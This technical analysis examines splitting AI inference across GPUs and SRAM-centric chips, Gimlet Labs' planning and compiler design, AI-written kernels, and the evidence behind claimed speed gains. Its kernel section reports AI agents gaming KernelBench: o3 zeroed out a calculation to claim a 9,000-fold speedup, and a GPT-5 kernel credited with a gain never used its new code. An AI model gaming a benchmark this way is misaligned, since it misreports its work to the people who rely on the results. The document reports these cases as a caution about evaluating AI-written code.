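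Attention needs more memory with every user and every token, while the feed-forward weights take up a fixed amount. Nvidia therefore divides the work between Rubin GPUs and Groq 3 LPX, a rack of 256 SRAM-centric chips that it sells as a companion to the GPUs. A GPU computes the attention for a layer and sends the result to the LPX chips, which run the feed-forward part and send their result back so that the GPU can start on the next layer.

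Each message carries only 5,000 to 9,000 numbers per token in the models Hadidi studied, which a fast link can transmit in a fraction of a microsecond. But in DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, each token would cross the network 116 times, so a link's fixed delay matters much more than its bandwidth. Ma and Patterson make the same point about inference in general.

In the 60 GB model, moving the feed-forward weights from the GPU to 20 Corsair cards would save about 1.8 milliseconds per token. If the model has 80 layers, each token requires 160 crossings between the GPU and the cards, so the saving disappears once a crossing takes more than 11 microseconds. Hadidi assumes about 4 microseconds for one hop across a data-centre network, which would preserve a useful part of the saving. Tschand and colleagues measured between 65 and 131 microseconds for a round trip in their test system, which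 would make the split much slower than keeping the weights on the GPU.

These delays also limit the top speed. DeepSeek-V3's 116 crossings take 0.46 milliseconds at 4 microseconds each. Gimlet and Cerebras announced a target of 3,000 tokens per second, which allows 0.33 milliseconds per token. A model with that many crossings could reach that target only with faster links, or with speculative decoding to get several tokens from each pass.

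Operators can reduce the idle time caused by crossings by dividing users into groups and working on one group's attention while another group's data is in transit or on the other kind of chip. In Hadidi's model, the time per layer is either the slowest stage's time multiplied by the number of groups or the time for one complete round trip, whichever is longer. Suppose attention and the feed-forward part each take 20 microseconds and each crossing takes 5. With one group, a layer takes 50 microseconds and each kind of chip is idle more than half the time. With three groups, a layer takes 60 microseconds, but the system produces three groups' worth of output and neither kind of chip is idle.

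So hiding the delay raises throughput, but each user waits slightly longer. It also takes up memory, because every additional group needs its KV caches kept ready (Fan, 2026, *Q-First*). *Analytical Provisioning for Attention-FFN Disaggregated LLM Serving under Stochastic Workloads* (2026) explains that attention takes longer as the answers grow, while the feed-forward part doesn't, so the feed-forward chips start to wait again.

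Researchers disagree about whether this split is worthwhile. Hadidi, who worked at d-Matrix during part of the study, used simulations to compare it with the simpler separation of prefill and decode. When both methods had the same power budget and each used its best arrangement, splitting the layers had no reliable advantage. Tschand and colleagues modelled Rubin with LPX and found that the same split could serve a user 1.7 to 2.4 times as fast as GPUs alone.

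The two results are compatible because the studies tested different things. Hadidi's main comparison measured how many requests a system could handle if each user received at least 20 tokens per second, and the strictest target was 100. Tschand and colleagues looked for the highest possible speed, which is closer to what Gimlet sells. Even there, GPUs with speculative decoding reached 1.5 to 1.6 times the speed of GPUs without it, which removes much of the lead. Several of these researchers work for Nvidia, which sells both products.

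Newer models may suit the method better. In Google's Gemma 4 31B, only 10 of the 60 layers use all the preceding text, and the others use just the last 1,024 tokens. Tschand and colleagues propose leaving those 10 layers on the GPU and moving everything else to the SRAM-centric chips. The data would then have to leave the GPU and return only once every six layers.

### Where SRAM runs out

Asgar and colleagues put today's largest models at 3 to 10 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, a 3-trillion-parameter model would need 1,500 Corsair cards to hold its weights, and those cards could draw 900 kilowatts. When Tschand and colleagues modeled a system combining Rubin and LPX chips, they allowed 590 kilowatts for GLM-5.2 so that the system would have enough LPX chips to hold the weights. Gemma 4 31B needed 45 kilowatts. None of the systems chosen in Hadidi's simulations used SRAM-centric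 chips, because keeping the feed-forward weights in SRAM would have exceeded the 128-kilowatt power limit.

An operator with a small service can't start with a tenth of such a system, because if the SRAM can't hold all the weights assigned to it, the chips have to fetch some of them from slower memory. Corsair also has 256 GB of this slower memory, but it can be read at only 400 gigabytes per second. Reading the 60 GB model from it would take 150 milliseconds, which would limit output to fewer than seven tokens per second. Ma and Patterson, who both work at Google, conclude that "SRAM-only solutions are insufficient" and note that Cerebras and Groq had to add external memory to their designs.

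Long contexts are a separate problem because every user needs their own cache. In the Llama example, one user with 128,000 tokens would need 22 Corsair cards for the cache alone. An LPX rack has 128 GB of SRAM, so it could hold the 60 GB model and one such user's cache, but not two. According to Activant Capital's *Speed was a niche, now it's strategic* (2026), roughly half of all coding-agent requests are too long for Cerebras systems. The median request in the data it cites is 96,300 tokens, so the share above 128,000 must be less than half.

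SRAM-centric chips also lose their advantage as batches grow. Corsair reaches its limit of 16 operations per byte with eight users, and beyond that its arithmetic speed limits its performance. A GPU can keep sharing its weights among hundreds of users, so it remains the better choice for cheap bulk work.

Model designers can reduce the demands on memory. In one of Hadidi's scenarios, based on the Chinese model Kimi K2, the cache takes up 35 kilobytes per token instead of 330, so 128,000 tokens fit into 4.6 GB. Gemma 4 31B also needs little memory for long texts, because most of its layers use only the latest part of the text. Nvidia reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured a median of 3,431 tokens per second for this model on an LPX system with 100,000 tokens of context. But Gemma 4 31B has about a hundredth as many parameters as the smallest frontier model that Asgar and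 colleagues describe.

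## How does the software decide which chip runs which part?

The best way to divide a model among several kinds of chip depends on the model, the length of the text and the delay on the links between them, so somebody has to work it out again for each new model or chip. Gimlet wants software to do this. *Efficient and Scalable Agentic AI with Heterogeneous Systems* (Asgar, Nguyen and Katti, 2025), published three months before the company's launch, gives the most detailed account of the method.

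The paper presents a design for making agents cheaper and some preliminary results. Gimlet has not published an equally detailed description of the high-speed service it sells now. Sachin Katti, the third author, worked at both Stanford and Intel, which makes one of the chips that do best in the paper.

### An agent as a graph of tasks

Asgar and colleagues represent an agent as a graph, a set of tasks joined by arrows that show which tasks have to wait for another's output. Their example is a voice assistant that can search the web. Speech recognition turns the user's question into text, which goes to a language model. If the model needs more information, the program runs a search and sends the results back to the model, perhaps several times. Finally, another program turns the answer into speech.

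The graph shows which tasks can run at the same time, such as two searches that don't depend on each other. It can also contain smaller graphs. A call to a language model consists of prefill and decode, and a whole agent can be one task inside a larger agent. Loops are harder to plan for, because nobody knows in advance how many searches a question will take. The paper suggests setting a maximum number of rounds or saving the state between them.

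Each task needs a different mix of arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth, memory capacity, network bandwidth, disk space and CPU work. A web search, for example, needs a network connection and a CPU but hardly any specialised arithmetic. The paper's charts give rough estimates of these needs, scoring each type of task from 0 to 10 on each one. To choose a chip, the software needs actual quantities, which it can calculate or take from earlier runs.

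### The time and cost of each choice

For every task, the planner estimates how long each kind of chip would take and what it would cost. The formulas use these symbols:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| i, j, r | a task, a kind of chip, and a resource (computation, memory or bandwidth) |
| θᵢⱼᵣ | how much of resource r task i uses on chip j |
| perfⱼᵣ | how fast chip j supplies that resource |
| capⱼᵣ | how much of that resource is available in total |
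| lᵢ | the task's fixed delay, such as the time to start a program |
| dᵢⱼ | the time to move data between devices |
| δᵢⱼ | the time that chips sharing a task spend waiting for each other |
| cⱼᵣ | the price of one unit of the resource |
| γ | the cost the planner assigns to each unit of transfer time |
| xᵢⱼ | the share of task i that runs on chip j |
| sᵢ | the amount by which task i exceeds its time limit |
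| λ | the penalty for each unit of excess time |
| T, R | the time limit and the minimum throughput |

The time for one task on one kind of chip is

tᵢⱼ = maxᵣ(θᵢⱼᵣ ÷ perfⱼᵣ) + lᵢ + dᵢⱼ + δᵢⱼ

The first term is the time taken by the slowest resource alone. When the 60 GB model runs on a Rubin GPU for a single user, a decode pass takes about 0.007 milliseconds for arithmetic and 3.1 milliseconds for reading the weights, so the estimate is 3.1 milliseconds plus the three delays.

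The cost is

costᵢⱼ = Σᵣ(θᵢⱼᵣ × cⱼᵣ) + γ × dᵢⱼ

where Σᵣ means adding up all the resources. This formula counts only what a task uses, but the owner of a chip pays for all of it, including the arithmetic units that stand idle during decode. The unit prices therefore have to include an allowance for idle capacity.

The planner then looks for the shares xᵢⱼ that minimise

Σᵢ Σⱼ(xᵢⱼ × costᵢⱼ) + λ × Σᵢ sᵢ

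under these conditions:

- The shares of each task add up to 1, so the system does all the work: Σⱼ xᵢⱼ = 1.
- Each share lies between 0 and 1. In most systems it is exactly 0 or 1, because one kind of chip runs the whole task.
- Each task stays within the time limit, apart from any excess that the planner accepts: tᵢ − sᵢ ≤ T, where tᵢ = Σⱼ(xᵢⱼ × tᵢⱼ) and sᵢ is at least 0.
- The tasks on a kind of chip don't use more of any resource than it has: Σᵢ(xᵢⱼ × θᵢⱼᵣ) ≤ capⱼᵣ.
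- If the operator wants a minimum throughput, Σᵢ(1 ÷ tᵢ) ≥ R.

The penalty λ determines how strict the time limit is. With a low penalty, the planner accepts a small delay if it saves enough money. If the penalty is extremely high, the planner exceeds the limit only when it has to.

Asgar and colleagues call this a convex problem, which means standard methods can reliably find the best solution. That is true of a simplified version in which the planner can split tasks into any fractions and ignores the throughput condition. The throughput condition is not convex when there is more than one task, and neither is a rule that every task must run whole. With ten tasks and six kinds of chip, there are about 60 million ways to assign whole tasks. Modern solvers can rule out most of these without checking each one, so the planner may still work well, but the paper's guarantee doesn't apply when either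 condition is included.

Transfer time is another complication because it depends on where the neighbouring tasks run, whereas dᵢⱼ depends only on the task and its own chip. A working planner therefore has to consider pairs of tasks together.

### A worked example with a 120-millisecond limit

The paper applies the method to one request with 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, using invented figures. The operator has fast, expensive chips and slower, cheaper ones. The fast chips take 80 milliseconds for prefill and 25 for decode, and cost $0.00008 per input token and $0.00006 per output token. The cheap chips take 130 and 30 milliseconds, and cost $0.00005 and $0.00002. Moving the KV cache from a fast chip to a cheap one takes 10 milliseconds and costs $0.000005 per input token.

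| Prefill | Decode | Time | Cost | Within 120 ms? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Fast | 80 + 25 = 105 ms | $0.08 + $0.03 = $0.11 | Yes |
| Fast | Cheap | 80 + 10 + 30 = 120 ms | $0.08 + $0.005 + $0.01 = $0.095 | Yes |
| Cheap | Cheap | 130 + 30 = 160 ms | $0.05 + $0.01 = $0.06 | No |

The planner assigns prefill to fast chips and decode to cheap ones, which saves 14% compared with using fast chips for both. Running decode on cheap chips costs a third as much and takes only 5 milliseconds longer, plus the transfer time. Running prefill on cheap chips would save less than 40% and take 50 milliseconds longer. The paper leaves out the fourth combination, with prefill on cheap chips and decode on fast ones. It would take at least 155 milliseconds and cost at least $0.08, so the planner would reject it too.

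The chosen plan takes all the time allowed. If the transfer took 11 milliseconds, the plan would exceed the limit by one millisecond, and the planner would keep it only if λ were below $0.015 per millisecond. With λ below about $0.0009, the planner would run everything on the cheap chips, with a delay of 40 milliseconds.

The paper's printed example contains two mistakes. Its price table lists the fast chips at $0.0008 and $0.0006 per token, ten times the values used in its calculation. The paper also puts the all-cheap plan at $0.07, although its own figures add up to $0.06. Neither mistake changes which plan is chosen. At the table's higher prices, the all-fast plan would cost $1.10 and the split plan $0.815, and the all-cheap plan would still be too slow.

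The decode times are also strange, because writing 500 tokens in 25 milliseconds would mean 20,000 tokens per second, nearly seven times the target that Gimlet and Cerebras later announced. The figures make more sense if they refer to a single decode pass, in which case the limit covers only the wait for the second token. The whole answer would then take about 12.6 seconds on the fast chips, or 15.1 seconds with decode on the cheaper ones.

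The formula limits the time for each task separately, while the example limits the total time for both tasks. How the limit is applied matters a great deal for agents, because one that makes 40 calls in a row could meet a 120-millisecond limit on every call and still take nearly five seconds. Averages can also hide delays. If the planner sent half of all prefill work to each kind of chip, the average time would be 105 milliseconds, but half the users would wait 130.

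### From a plan to running code

Developers often write agents in Python with a library such as LangChain. The code describes what the agent should do, but not how much memory each step needs or which steps could run on separate machines. The design therefore translates the code into a form that makes these details explicit, using MLIR (Multi-Level Intermediate Representation), an open-source framework for building compilers. A compiler turns a program into instructions for a particular machine, and an intermediate representation is a form of the program between the original code and those instructions. MLIR lets engineers define sets of operations, called dialects, at different levels of detail.

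Asgar and colleagues show how this would work for an agent with a memory, a search tool and a calculator. At the upper level, the call to the language model and each use of a tool are single operations. At the lower level, the compiler splits the model call into prefill and decode, and each tool use into a lookup and a computation. For a mixture-of-experts model, it also shows which experts can run in parallel. The compiler can also combine neighbouring operations to avoid moving data between them.

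These operations are not yet tied to a particular make of chip. The compiler uses them to estimate the resources and times that go into the planner's formulas. After the planner chooses a chip for each part, the compiler translates the part for that chip, often with software from the chip's manufacturer.

The current product seems to follow the same steps. Serrino told Sekar and Lyons that Gimlet's software records the operations performed by a program written in PyTorch, a popular library for building AI models. The software turns these operations into a graph, looks for the best places to divide the graph, and prepares each segment for its chip. Gimlet uses the manufacturers' own tools rather than trying to replace them, so the segments for Nvidia's chips go through Nvidia's TensorRT.

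Other evidence also suggests that much of the design survives. Gimlet Labs' *Member of Technical Staff* (2026), a job advertisement for compiler engineers, lists MLIR, execution planning and scheduling across different hardware among the duties. According to Raghuram and colleagues, the software balances latency, throughput and cost, and can divide a model by layer or even by individual operation. The paper's cost study only separated prefill from decode.

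It is unclear whether the product still solves the same optimisation problem as the paper. The paper's method minimises cost within a time limit, whereas a service that sells speed might instead minimise time within a power limit. The method allows other goals, but the paper doesn't test them.

#### Planning and routing

Solving the planning problem for every request would take too long, so the design separates planning from serving. The planner monitors the hardware and the workload, and assigns models, or parts of models, to each machine. For each request, a router then looks for a machine that already has the right model loaded and, if possible, the user's KV cache in memory.

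This can save a lot of work. In the model from the earlier example, the KV cache for an agent with 100,000 tokens of history takes up about 33 GB. If the router sent the agent's next call to another machine, the system would have to either copy those 33 GB or process the whole history again.

Each machine also has a runtime, the software that runs its part of the model and manages its memory. The runtime collects performance measurements, which help the planner improve its estimates. A separate cache manager moves rarely used KV caches to slower memory or disk. According to the paper, the system is meant for clusters of machines that run software such as Kubernetes.

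The right number of prefill and decode machines changes with demand. In *Splitting LLM inference across different hardware platforms*, a company post from October 2025, Asgar, Nguyen and colleagues propose a shared pool in which any chip can take on any task. An earlier research system, Splitwise, instead keeps one group of GPUs for prefill, one for decode and a third that can switch to whichever task is short of capacity. A shared pool works best when the chips are versatile. SRAM-centric chips bought for decode won't be much use during a rush of long prompts.

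Gimlet Labs' *Designing infrastructure for running efficient AI workloads*, from the same month, adds another step before planning. A "distillation engine" would train a smaller model to imitate a larger one on the customer's task. This can save much computation, but unlike a change of chip, it gives the customer a different model, whose answers may be worse. Raghuram and colleagues don't mention distillation in their account of the product.

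### Kernels written by AI

A planner can only use a chip that has suitable kernels. A kernel is a small program that performs one operation, or a few together, on a particular kind of chip. If one operation lacks a kernel, the system may have to send the data to another machine and back just for that step. *KernelEvolve* (2025), about a system at Meta, reports that such gaps forced the company to split work between machines, which added 10 to 20 milliseconds of network delay. Meta now uses AI agents to write the missing kernels.

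Gimlet's system for this is KForge. Sereda, Bartan and colleagues (2026), in *KForge*, describe a loop with two AI agents. It normally starts with a working PyTorch version of the operation:

1. A generation agent writes a kernel.
2. The system compiles it, runs it and compares its output with the original's.
3. If any of these steps fails, the agent receives the error and tries again.
4. Once the output is correct, a performance-analysis agent studies measurements of how the kernel used the chip and recommends one change.
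5. The generation agent rewrites the kernel, and the loop continues.

The second agent exists partly because performance measurements are long and mostly irrelevant, and language models find information less reliably in long texts. On Apple computers, it can work from screenshots, because data isn't easy to extract from Apple's measuring tool.

Gimlet has reported these average speed-ups:

| Published | Chip | Compared with | Speed-up |
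|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025, later revised | Apple M4 Max | PyTorch | 1.87× on the first version of the benchmark, 1.22× to 1.24× on the next |
| October 2025 | Nvidia H100 | The faster of two PyTorch modes | 1.8× on the first version |
| June 2026 | Intel Arc B580 | The faster of two PyTorch modes | 5.13× on 37 problems |
| June 2026 | Nvidia B200 | Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM | 1.02× for a whole model |

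The B200 comparison is the most demanding because Nvidia's engineers have spent years optimising TensorRT-LLM. Sereda and colleagues replaced three kernels in gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. Tested separately, the new kernels were mostly faster, by up to 43%. With all three in place, the model's output rose 2.1%, from 2,602 to 2,657 tokens per second. Each run of these kernels takes two or three microseconds, while a decode pass for the batch of eight takes about three milliseconds, so even a large speedup in the kernels has little effect on the total.

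The 2.1% gain was very consistent over seven runs. To keep it consistent, the researchers fixed the GPU's clock speed and turned off automatic selection of Nvidia's kernels, because the selection varied between runs. A production server would normally leave automatic selection on, so its gain might differ.

The fivefold gain on the Intel chip shows how much AI-written kernels can help where good ones don't exist yet. Most of the benchmark's problems consist of a matrix multiplication and several simpler steps. PyTorch often writes the intermediate results to memory after each step and reads them back for the next, while the new kernels combine all the steps. They also multiply with 16-bit numbers, whereas the problems use 32-bit numbers by default. Some of the gain therefore probably comes from lower precision, but the paper doesn't report how much.

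The earlier results depend heavily on the benchmark, KernelBench, a collection of 250 PyTorch programs. In Gimlet Labs' *Speeding up PyTorch inference on Apple devices with AI-generated Metal kernels*, most of the original 87% gain disappeared when the company switched to a newer version of the benchmark with larger and more realistic problems. The company now calls the lower figure the most accurate. The results in Gimlet Labs' *Benchmarking AI-generated CUDA kernels on an H100* come from the old version, and the gain was smaller on complete models (1.4 times) than on simple operations (2.3 times).

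In both posts, Gimlet counts a kernel that fails or runs slower than the original code as a speed-up of 1, because the system would go back to the original code. This reflects what a customer would get, but it raises the average. If one kernel halves the speed and another doubles it, the geometric mean of their speed-ups is 1, but Gimlet's rule makes it 1.4.

AI agents can also get high scores without writing a better kernel. One KernelBench program set every positive number to zero, then every negative number, so its output was always zero. OpenAI's o3 model replaced the whole calculation with zeros and made the program more than 9,000 times faster. Gimlet excluded this case and three like it. In another example from the Apple post, Gimlet credits GPT-5 with making a model 4.65 times faster by combining kernels. That result is harder to interpret because the printed code never uses the new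 kernels and runs ordinary PyTorch operations instead.

*KernelBench v0.1*, by Scaling Intelligence Lab, the Stanford group behind the benchmark, warns that new tricks appear even after the group blocks known ones, and advises people to inspect any kernel with a high score. To check correctness in the Apple tests, Gimlet compared each kernel's output with the original's on 100 random inputs and allowed small differences. This would catch most errors but might miss one that appears only with unusual inputs. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer, Serrino said that people still need to supervise the process.

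KForge supports chips from Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Apple. The paper doesn't cover Cerebras or d-Matrix, whose chips matter most for Gimlet's fastest services. For those chips, Gimlet presumably relies more on the manufacturers' tools and on its own engineers.

### What the paper predicted about costs

Asgar and colleagues tested their method on the voice assistant. The planner put speech processing and web search on CPUs, which left the language model as the main cost. They tried Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, in 8-bit and 16-bit versions. One workload had 4,096 input tokens and 512 output tokens, as in summarizing a text, and the other had the reverse, as in a long chain of reasoning.

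For each workload they calculated how many tokens an operator would get for its money with different pairs of chips. The interactive version had to produce the first token within 250 milliseconds and each later one within 20 milliseconds, while the offline version had no time limit. These are the main chips in the comparison:

| Chip | Price | Memory bandwidth | Price per GB/s | Stated cost per hour |
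|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | $25,000 | 3,350 GB/s | $7.46 | $0.60 |
| Nvidia B200 | $40,000 | 8,000 GB/s | $5.00 | $0.83 |
| Intel Gaudi 3 | $12,500 | 3,700 GB/s | $3.38 | $0.49 |

Gaudi 3 offers the cheapest memory bandwidth of the three, so it suits decode. The best pair overall was B200 for prefill and Gaudi 3 for decode. Pairing an H100 with a Gaudi 3 was often about as economical as using only B200s, and sometimes slightly better. An operator that already owned H100s could therefore add Gaudi 3s instead of replacing them with B200s. The case for this would be stronger if the H100s were partly paid off, which the study doesn't account for.

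In the October 2025 post, Asgar and colleagues compared B200s paired with Gaudi 3s to H100s used for both phases. The pairing produced about three times as many tokens per dollar on the workload with long inputs, and up to four times as many on the one with long outputs. On the long-output workload, B200s alone produced about 2.5 times as many, so most of the improvement came from replacing an older Nvidia chip, and adding Gaudi 3 contributed a further factor of about 1.6. The post's summary reports a gain of 1.7 times over single-vendor systems.

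These are predictions from a performance model of how pairs of chips would perform, which the researchers adjusted using benchmarks on H100, B200 and Gaudi 3 chips. The simulation assumed constant demand and an unlimited supply of hardware. The company did measure how long it takes to convert the KV cache between the different layouts that Nvidia and Intel chips use, which was only 20 to 50 microseconds. But the same post says that splitting one workload between different makes of chip was still difficult in practice.

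The stated hourly costs also conflict with the paper's own assumptions. The paper assumes that the operator borrows the purchase price at 8% interest, repays it over four years, and pays $0.40 per kilowatt-hour for electricity. On those terms, the repayments alone come to $0.84 an hour for an H100 and $1.34 for a B200, well above the totals in the table. For a Gaudi 3 they come to $0.42, which leaves just seven cents for electricity. The errors seem to be larger for Nvidia's chips, so correcting them would probably make Gaudi 3 look better.

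The study also leaves out the cost of data-centre space and of the engineering needed to make a system work. This favours the mixed systems, because an operator with two makes of chip will probably spend more on both.

The network may also need to be faster than the paper suggests. It says that links of 200 to 400 gigabits per second are sufficient for inputs of up to 32,000 tokens. According to its own formula for avoiding any delay before the second token, the link to each decode chip must carry

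KV cache size ÷ (time between tokens × number of decode chips)

With the 70-billion-parameter model in 16-bit form, a 32,000-token cache takes about 10.5 GB. Sending it to eight chips within 20 milliseconds would require more than 500 gigabits per second for each chip. An operator could avoid this by using more chips, storing the cache in 8-bit numbers, or sending each layer's cache as soon as it is ready.

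Splitwise provides some evidence from outside Gimlet, though only for two generations of Nvidia chip. According to Asgar and colleagues, it found that running both prefill and decode on newer H100s gave the most output for a fixed amount of power, while running both on older A100s gave the most for a fixed amount of money. Running prefill on H100s and decode on A100s did well on both measures but was best on neither, so an operator who cared only about power or only about money would have done better with one kind of chip.

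The paper's cost advantage is also for fairly slow service. Its limit of 20 milliseconds per token means 50 tokens per second for each user, a sixtieth of the speed that Gimlet and Cerebras are now aiming for. In October 2025 Gimlet promised more benchmarks, including some on AMD chips and mixture-of-experts models. The next hardware test in its technical posts was the March 2026 one on Corsair, which covered speed and energy.

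## How strong is the evidence for a three- to tenfold speed gain?

Gimlet has published one detailed speed test of a mixed system. When the system was set up for speed, adding a second kind of chip made a mid-sized model respond 2 to 5 times faster. The gain reached 10 times only in configurations set up to save energy. Gimlet and its investors also claim gains of up to 10 times on frontier models but have not published the data. No outside benchmark of Gimlet's cloud appears to be public.

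### What each claim compares

In March 2026 Gimlet advertised "3-10X faster speed for the same cost and power envelope" in a press release that Venture Capital Access Online published. According to CRN, the comparison was with traditional data centres. The same month, d-Matrix and Gimlet said in a joint release (d-Matrix, 2026) that combining d-Matrix's Corsair cards with GPUs gives a tenfold gain in both latency and throughput per watt.

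The September claims are worded differently. Asgar and colleagues repeat the range of 3 to 10 times, but elsewhere in the same post they give 5 to 10 times at equal power. In its press release, which also appears on Venture Capital Access Online, Gimlet claims "up to 10X gains in throughput and interactivity". Raghuram and colleagues use almost the same words and add that the gains are at equal power, so the investors probably got their number from Gimlet.

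| Claim | Date | Compared with | Held equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 10 times faster | March 2026 | Traditional data centres | Cost and power |
| 10 times better latency and throughput per watt | March 2026 | GPUs alone | Not stated |
| 3 to 10 times faster | September 2026 | Systems with one kind of chip | Not stated |
| 5 to 10 times faster, or a similar gain in throughput | September 2026 | Apparently the same | Power for speed, latency for throughput |
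| Up to 10 times in throughput and interactivity | September 2026 | Not stated | Power, in the investors' version |

None of these claims specifies a GPU, a model or a number of users. It is also unclear whether throughput and speed per user are supposed to rise together. The machine in the earlier example served 200 users at 25 tokens per second each, or 5,000 in total. If only its speed rose tenfold, it would serve 20 users at 250 tokens per second, and the total would stay the same. If only its throughput rose tenfold, it would serve 2,000 users at the old speed. If both rose tenfold, it would serve all 200 users at 250 tokens per second, for a total of 50,000. Asgar and colleagues promise more speed or more throughput. The press release and the investors could mean both at once, which would be a much bigger achievement.

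The same system can also show very different gains depending on whether total throughput or speed per user is held equal. In the earlier table, a Rubin GPU served one user at 307 tokens per second, or ten users at 223 each, for a total of 2,230. Suppose a mixed system with the same power could serve users at 307 tokens per second each and still produce 2,230 in total. It would be 1.4 times as fast per user as the GPU at equal throughput, and have 7.3 times the GPU's throughput at equal speed. Both numbers would be correct, but a company would probably advertise the larger one.

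### The test on d-Matrix's Corsair

Gimlet published its test on 11 March 2026, the day before the joint announcement with d-Matrix. The company used gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model with about 120 billion parameters, and sped it up by speculative decoding with a 1.6-billion-parameter draft model. Each request had about 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, the size of the contract and summary in the earlier example.

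The test compared three arrangements. In the first, GPUs ran the large model without speculation. In the second, GPUs also ran the draft model. In the third, the draft model ran on Corsair, while the large model stayed on GPUs and checked the draft model's guesses. Gimlet did not name the GPU, and some of the data came from modelling rather than measurement.

With the same draft model and the same energy use, the system with Corsair completed requests 2 to 5 times faster than GPUs alone in configurations tuned for interactivity, and up to 10 times faster in those tuned for energy. This comparison is fairer than most marketing claims because both systems used speculative decoding. But a customer who pays extra for speed will care mostly about the interactive configurations, where the gain was 2 to 5 times.

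The tenfold result is hard to explain by faster drafting alone. If only the draft model moves to Corsair, the large model still takes as long to process the prompt and check the guesses. Even if Corsair drafted instantly, the whole request could become ten times faster only if drafting had taken at least 90% of the time on the GPUs. An engineer who saw drafting take that much time would shorten the drafts or pick a smaller draft model.

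The batch sizes may also have differed. Corsair uses less energy for drafting, and an operator can use the saved energy to run smaller batches, which give each user faster answers. That would be a real advantage of the mixed system, but it would also make the speedup depend heavily on the energy budget, since a tight budget forces the GPUs to run large, slow batches.

The test also provides little evidence about today's largest models, which are roughly 25 to 80 times the size of gpt-oss-120b. It covers only the separation of drafting from checking. Gimlet has not published a comparable test of separating prefill from decode, the arrangement it credits with the lowest latency.

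### Most of the time saved came from speculative decoding

One example from the test has been repeated more than the rest:

| Arrangement | Time for one request | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs without speculation | About 25 seconds | |
| GPUs with speculation | Under 5 seconds | More than 5 times |
| GPUs with the draft model on Corsair | Under 2 seconds | 2.6 times |

The total speedup is about 13-fold, but Corsair contributes a factor of only 2.6. Speculative decoding on ordinary GPUs saved 20 of the roughly 23 seconds, and Corsair saved the other 3.

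In June d-Matrix (2026) announced full production of Corsair and said that mixing chips could speed up responses more than tenfold. In a footnote, the company cites Gimlet's test and says pairing Corsair with GPUs cut a 24-second response to under two seconds, "as opposed to using GPUs only". This credits the whole gain to the pairing, but a customer who already uses speculative decoding on GPUs would start from under five seconds rather than 24.

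The same release describes GPUs handling prefill and Corsair handling decode. In the test, though, the GPUs also did most of the decoding work, because the large model had to check every guess. The result therefore doesn't show how fast Corsair would run a large model's decode phase on its own.

The footnote also calls the work "independent testing by Gimlet Labs". Converge Digest, a trade publication, repeated the word "independent" and the reported drop from 24 seconds to under two. Gimlet doesn't make the chip, but it had as much reason as d-Matrix to want a good result, because it is d-Matrix's partner and planned to sell the combined system to selected customers in the second half of 2026.

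The fivefold gain from speculation on GPUs is unusually high. The data company Snowflake reports that speculative decoding made the gpt-oss models 1.6 to 1.8 times faster, and Baseten, which runs models for other businesses, got 60% more tokens per second from gpt-oss-120b on eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. If speculation had made Gimlet's GPUs only 1.7 times faster, the 25-second request would have taken about 15 seconds. The other companies' results suggest that few operators should expect a fivefold gain from speculation, but they don't refute Gimlet's result, because the companies used different software and probably different draft models and requests.

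A lighter draft model would also have made the GPUs more competitive. The software company Red Hat (2026) tested gpt-oss-120b with Eagle3, a method that adds a small drafting component to the large model and reuses its internal calculations. The gains lasted up to 200 simultaneous requests and cut costs by 19%, although engineers usually expect speculation to help only when a system has few users. Gimlet's comparison used the same 1.6-billion-parameter draft model on both sides, which isolates the effect of the chip, but a GPU operator could choose a lighter one.

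### How many guesses does the large model accept?

The gain from speculation depends on how many guesses the large model accepts in each round. Gimlet assumed that it would accept 4 guesses from a draft of 5, 7 from a draft of 10, 12 from a draft of 20 and 20 from a draft of 40.

A simple formula shows what these numbers imply. Let a be the probability that the large model accepts a guess, provided it has accepted all the earlier ones in the draft. The first guess survives with probability a, the second with probability a², and so on, because one wrong guess ends the round. For a draft of k tokens, the expected number of accepted guesses is

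a + a² + … + aᵏ = a(1 − aᵏ) ÷ (1 − a)

With a = 0.926 and k = 5, the formula gives 4.0, which matches Gimlet's assumption for the shortest draft. It matches the longer drafts only if a increases each time. The last two columns of this table are calculated from Gimlet's assumptions and don't come from its post.

| Draft length | Accepted guesses assumed by Gimlet | Value of a needed | Accepted guesses if a stays at 92.6% |
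|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 92.6% | 4.0 |
| 10 | 7 | 93.4% | 6.7 |
| 20 | 12 | 94.8% | 9.8 |
| 40 | 20 | 96.2% | 11.9 |

The increase from 92.6% to 96.2% cuts the chance of an error at each step roughly in half. A 40-token draft yields about 20 accepted guesses at 96.2% but only about 12 at 92.6%, where even an infinitely long draft would yield only 12.5.

A constant rate is probably too pessimistic, because some text is much easier to predict than other text. A model may accept dozens of guesses in a row when copying a clause from a contract, but reject the second guess when beginning an argument. Suppose half of all rounds fall in easy passages, where a is 99%, and half in hard ones, where it is 85%. Accepted guesses would then average 4.0, 7.0, 11.7 and 19.2 for the four draft lengths, very close to Gimlet's assumptions. Those assumptions are therefore possible for a workload with long,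 predictable passages, but a customer whose text is harder to predict would gain less from long drafts.

A 40-token draft produces 21 tokens per round under Gimlet's assumption and about 13 at the constant rate, including the large model's own token. If a round takes the same time in both cases, the answer takes about 60% longer to write at the constant rate.

The effect on the comparison between the chips depends on how long each side's drafts were. If both used 40 tokens, both would slow down by the same proportion and the ratio wouldn't change. If Corsair used 40 while the GPUs used 5, a tenfold advantage would shrink to about sixfold. Long drafts are most attractive on Corsair because it can generate them so quickly, so its best results are the most exposed to this problem.

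The fivefold gain on GPUs may also be in doubt. With a 5-token draft, a round produces at most five tokens on average, including the large model's own, and checking the draft takes at least as long as an ordinary pass. Speculation alone could then make the system at most five times faster, before counting drafting time. To gain more than that, Gimlet must have used longer drafts, smaller batches, or both.

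Even with these caveats, faster drafting still increases speed. A gain of about 2 times is credible even for short drafts, if the draft model takes up more than half the time of each round on the GPU.

### Outside benchmarks

Artificial Analysis, which sends requests to commercial AI services and records how quickly they respond, has extensive data on the model in Gimlet's test. In August 2026, its *gpt-oss-120b (high) Benchmarking und Analyse von API-Anbietern* listed 20 providers of the model. That November, its *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* listed 15. Gimlet was on neither list, possibly because it has been serving private customers.

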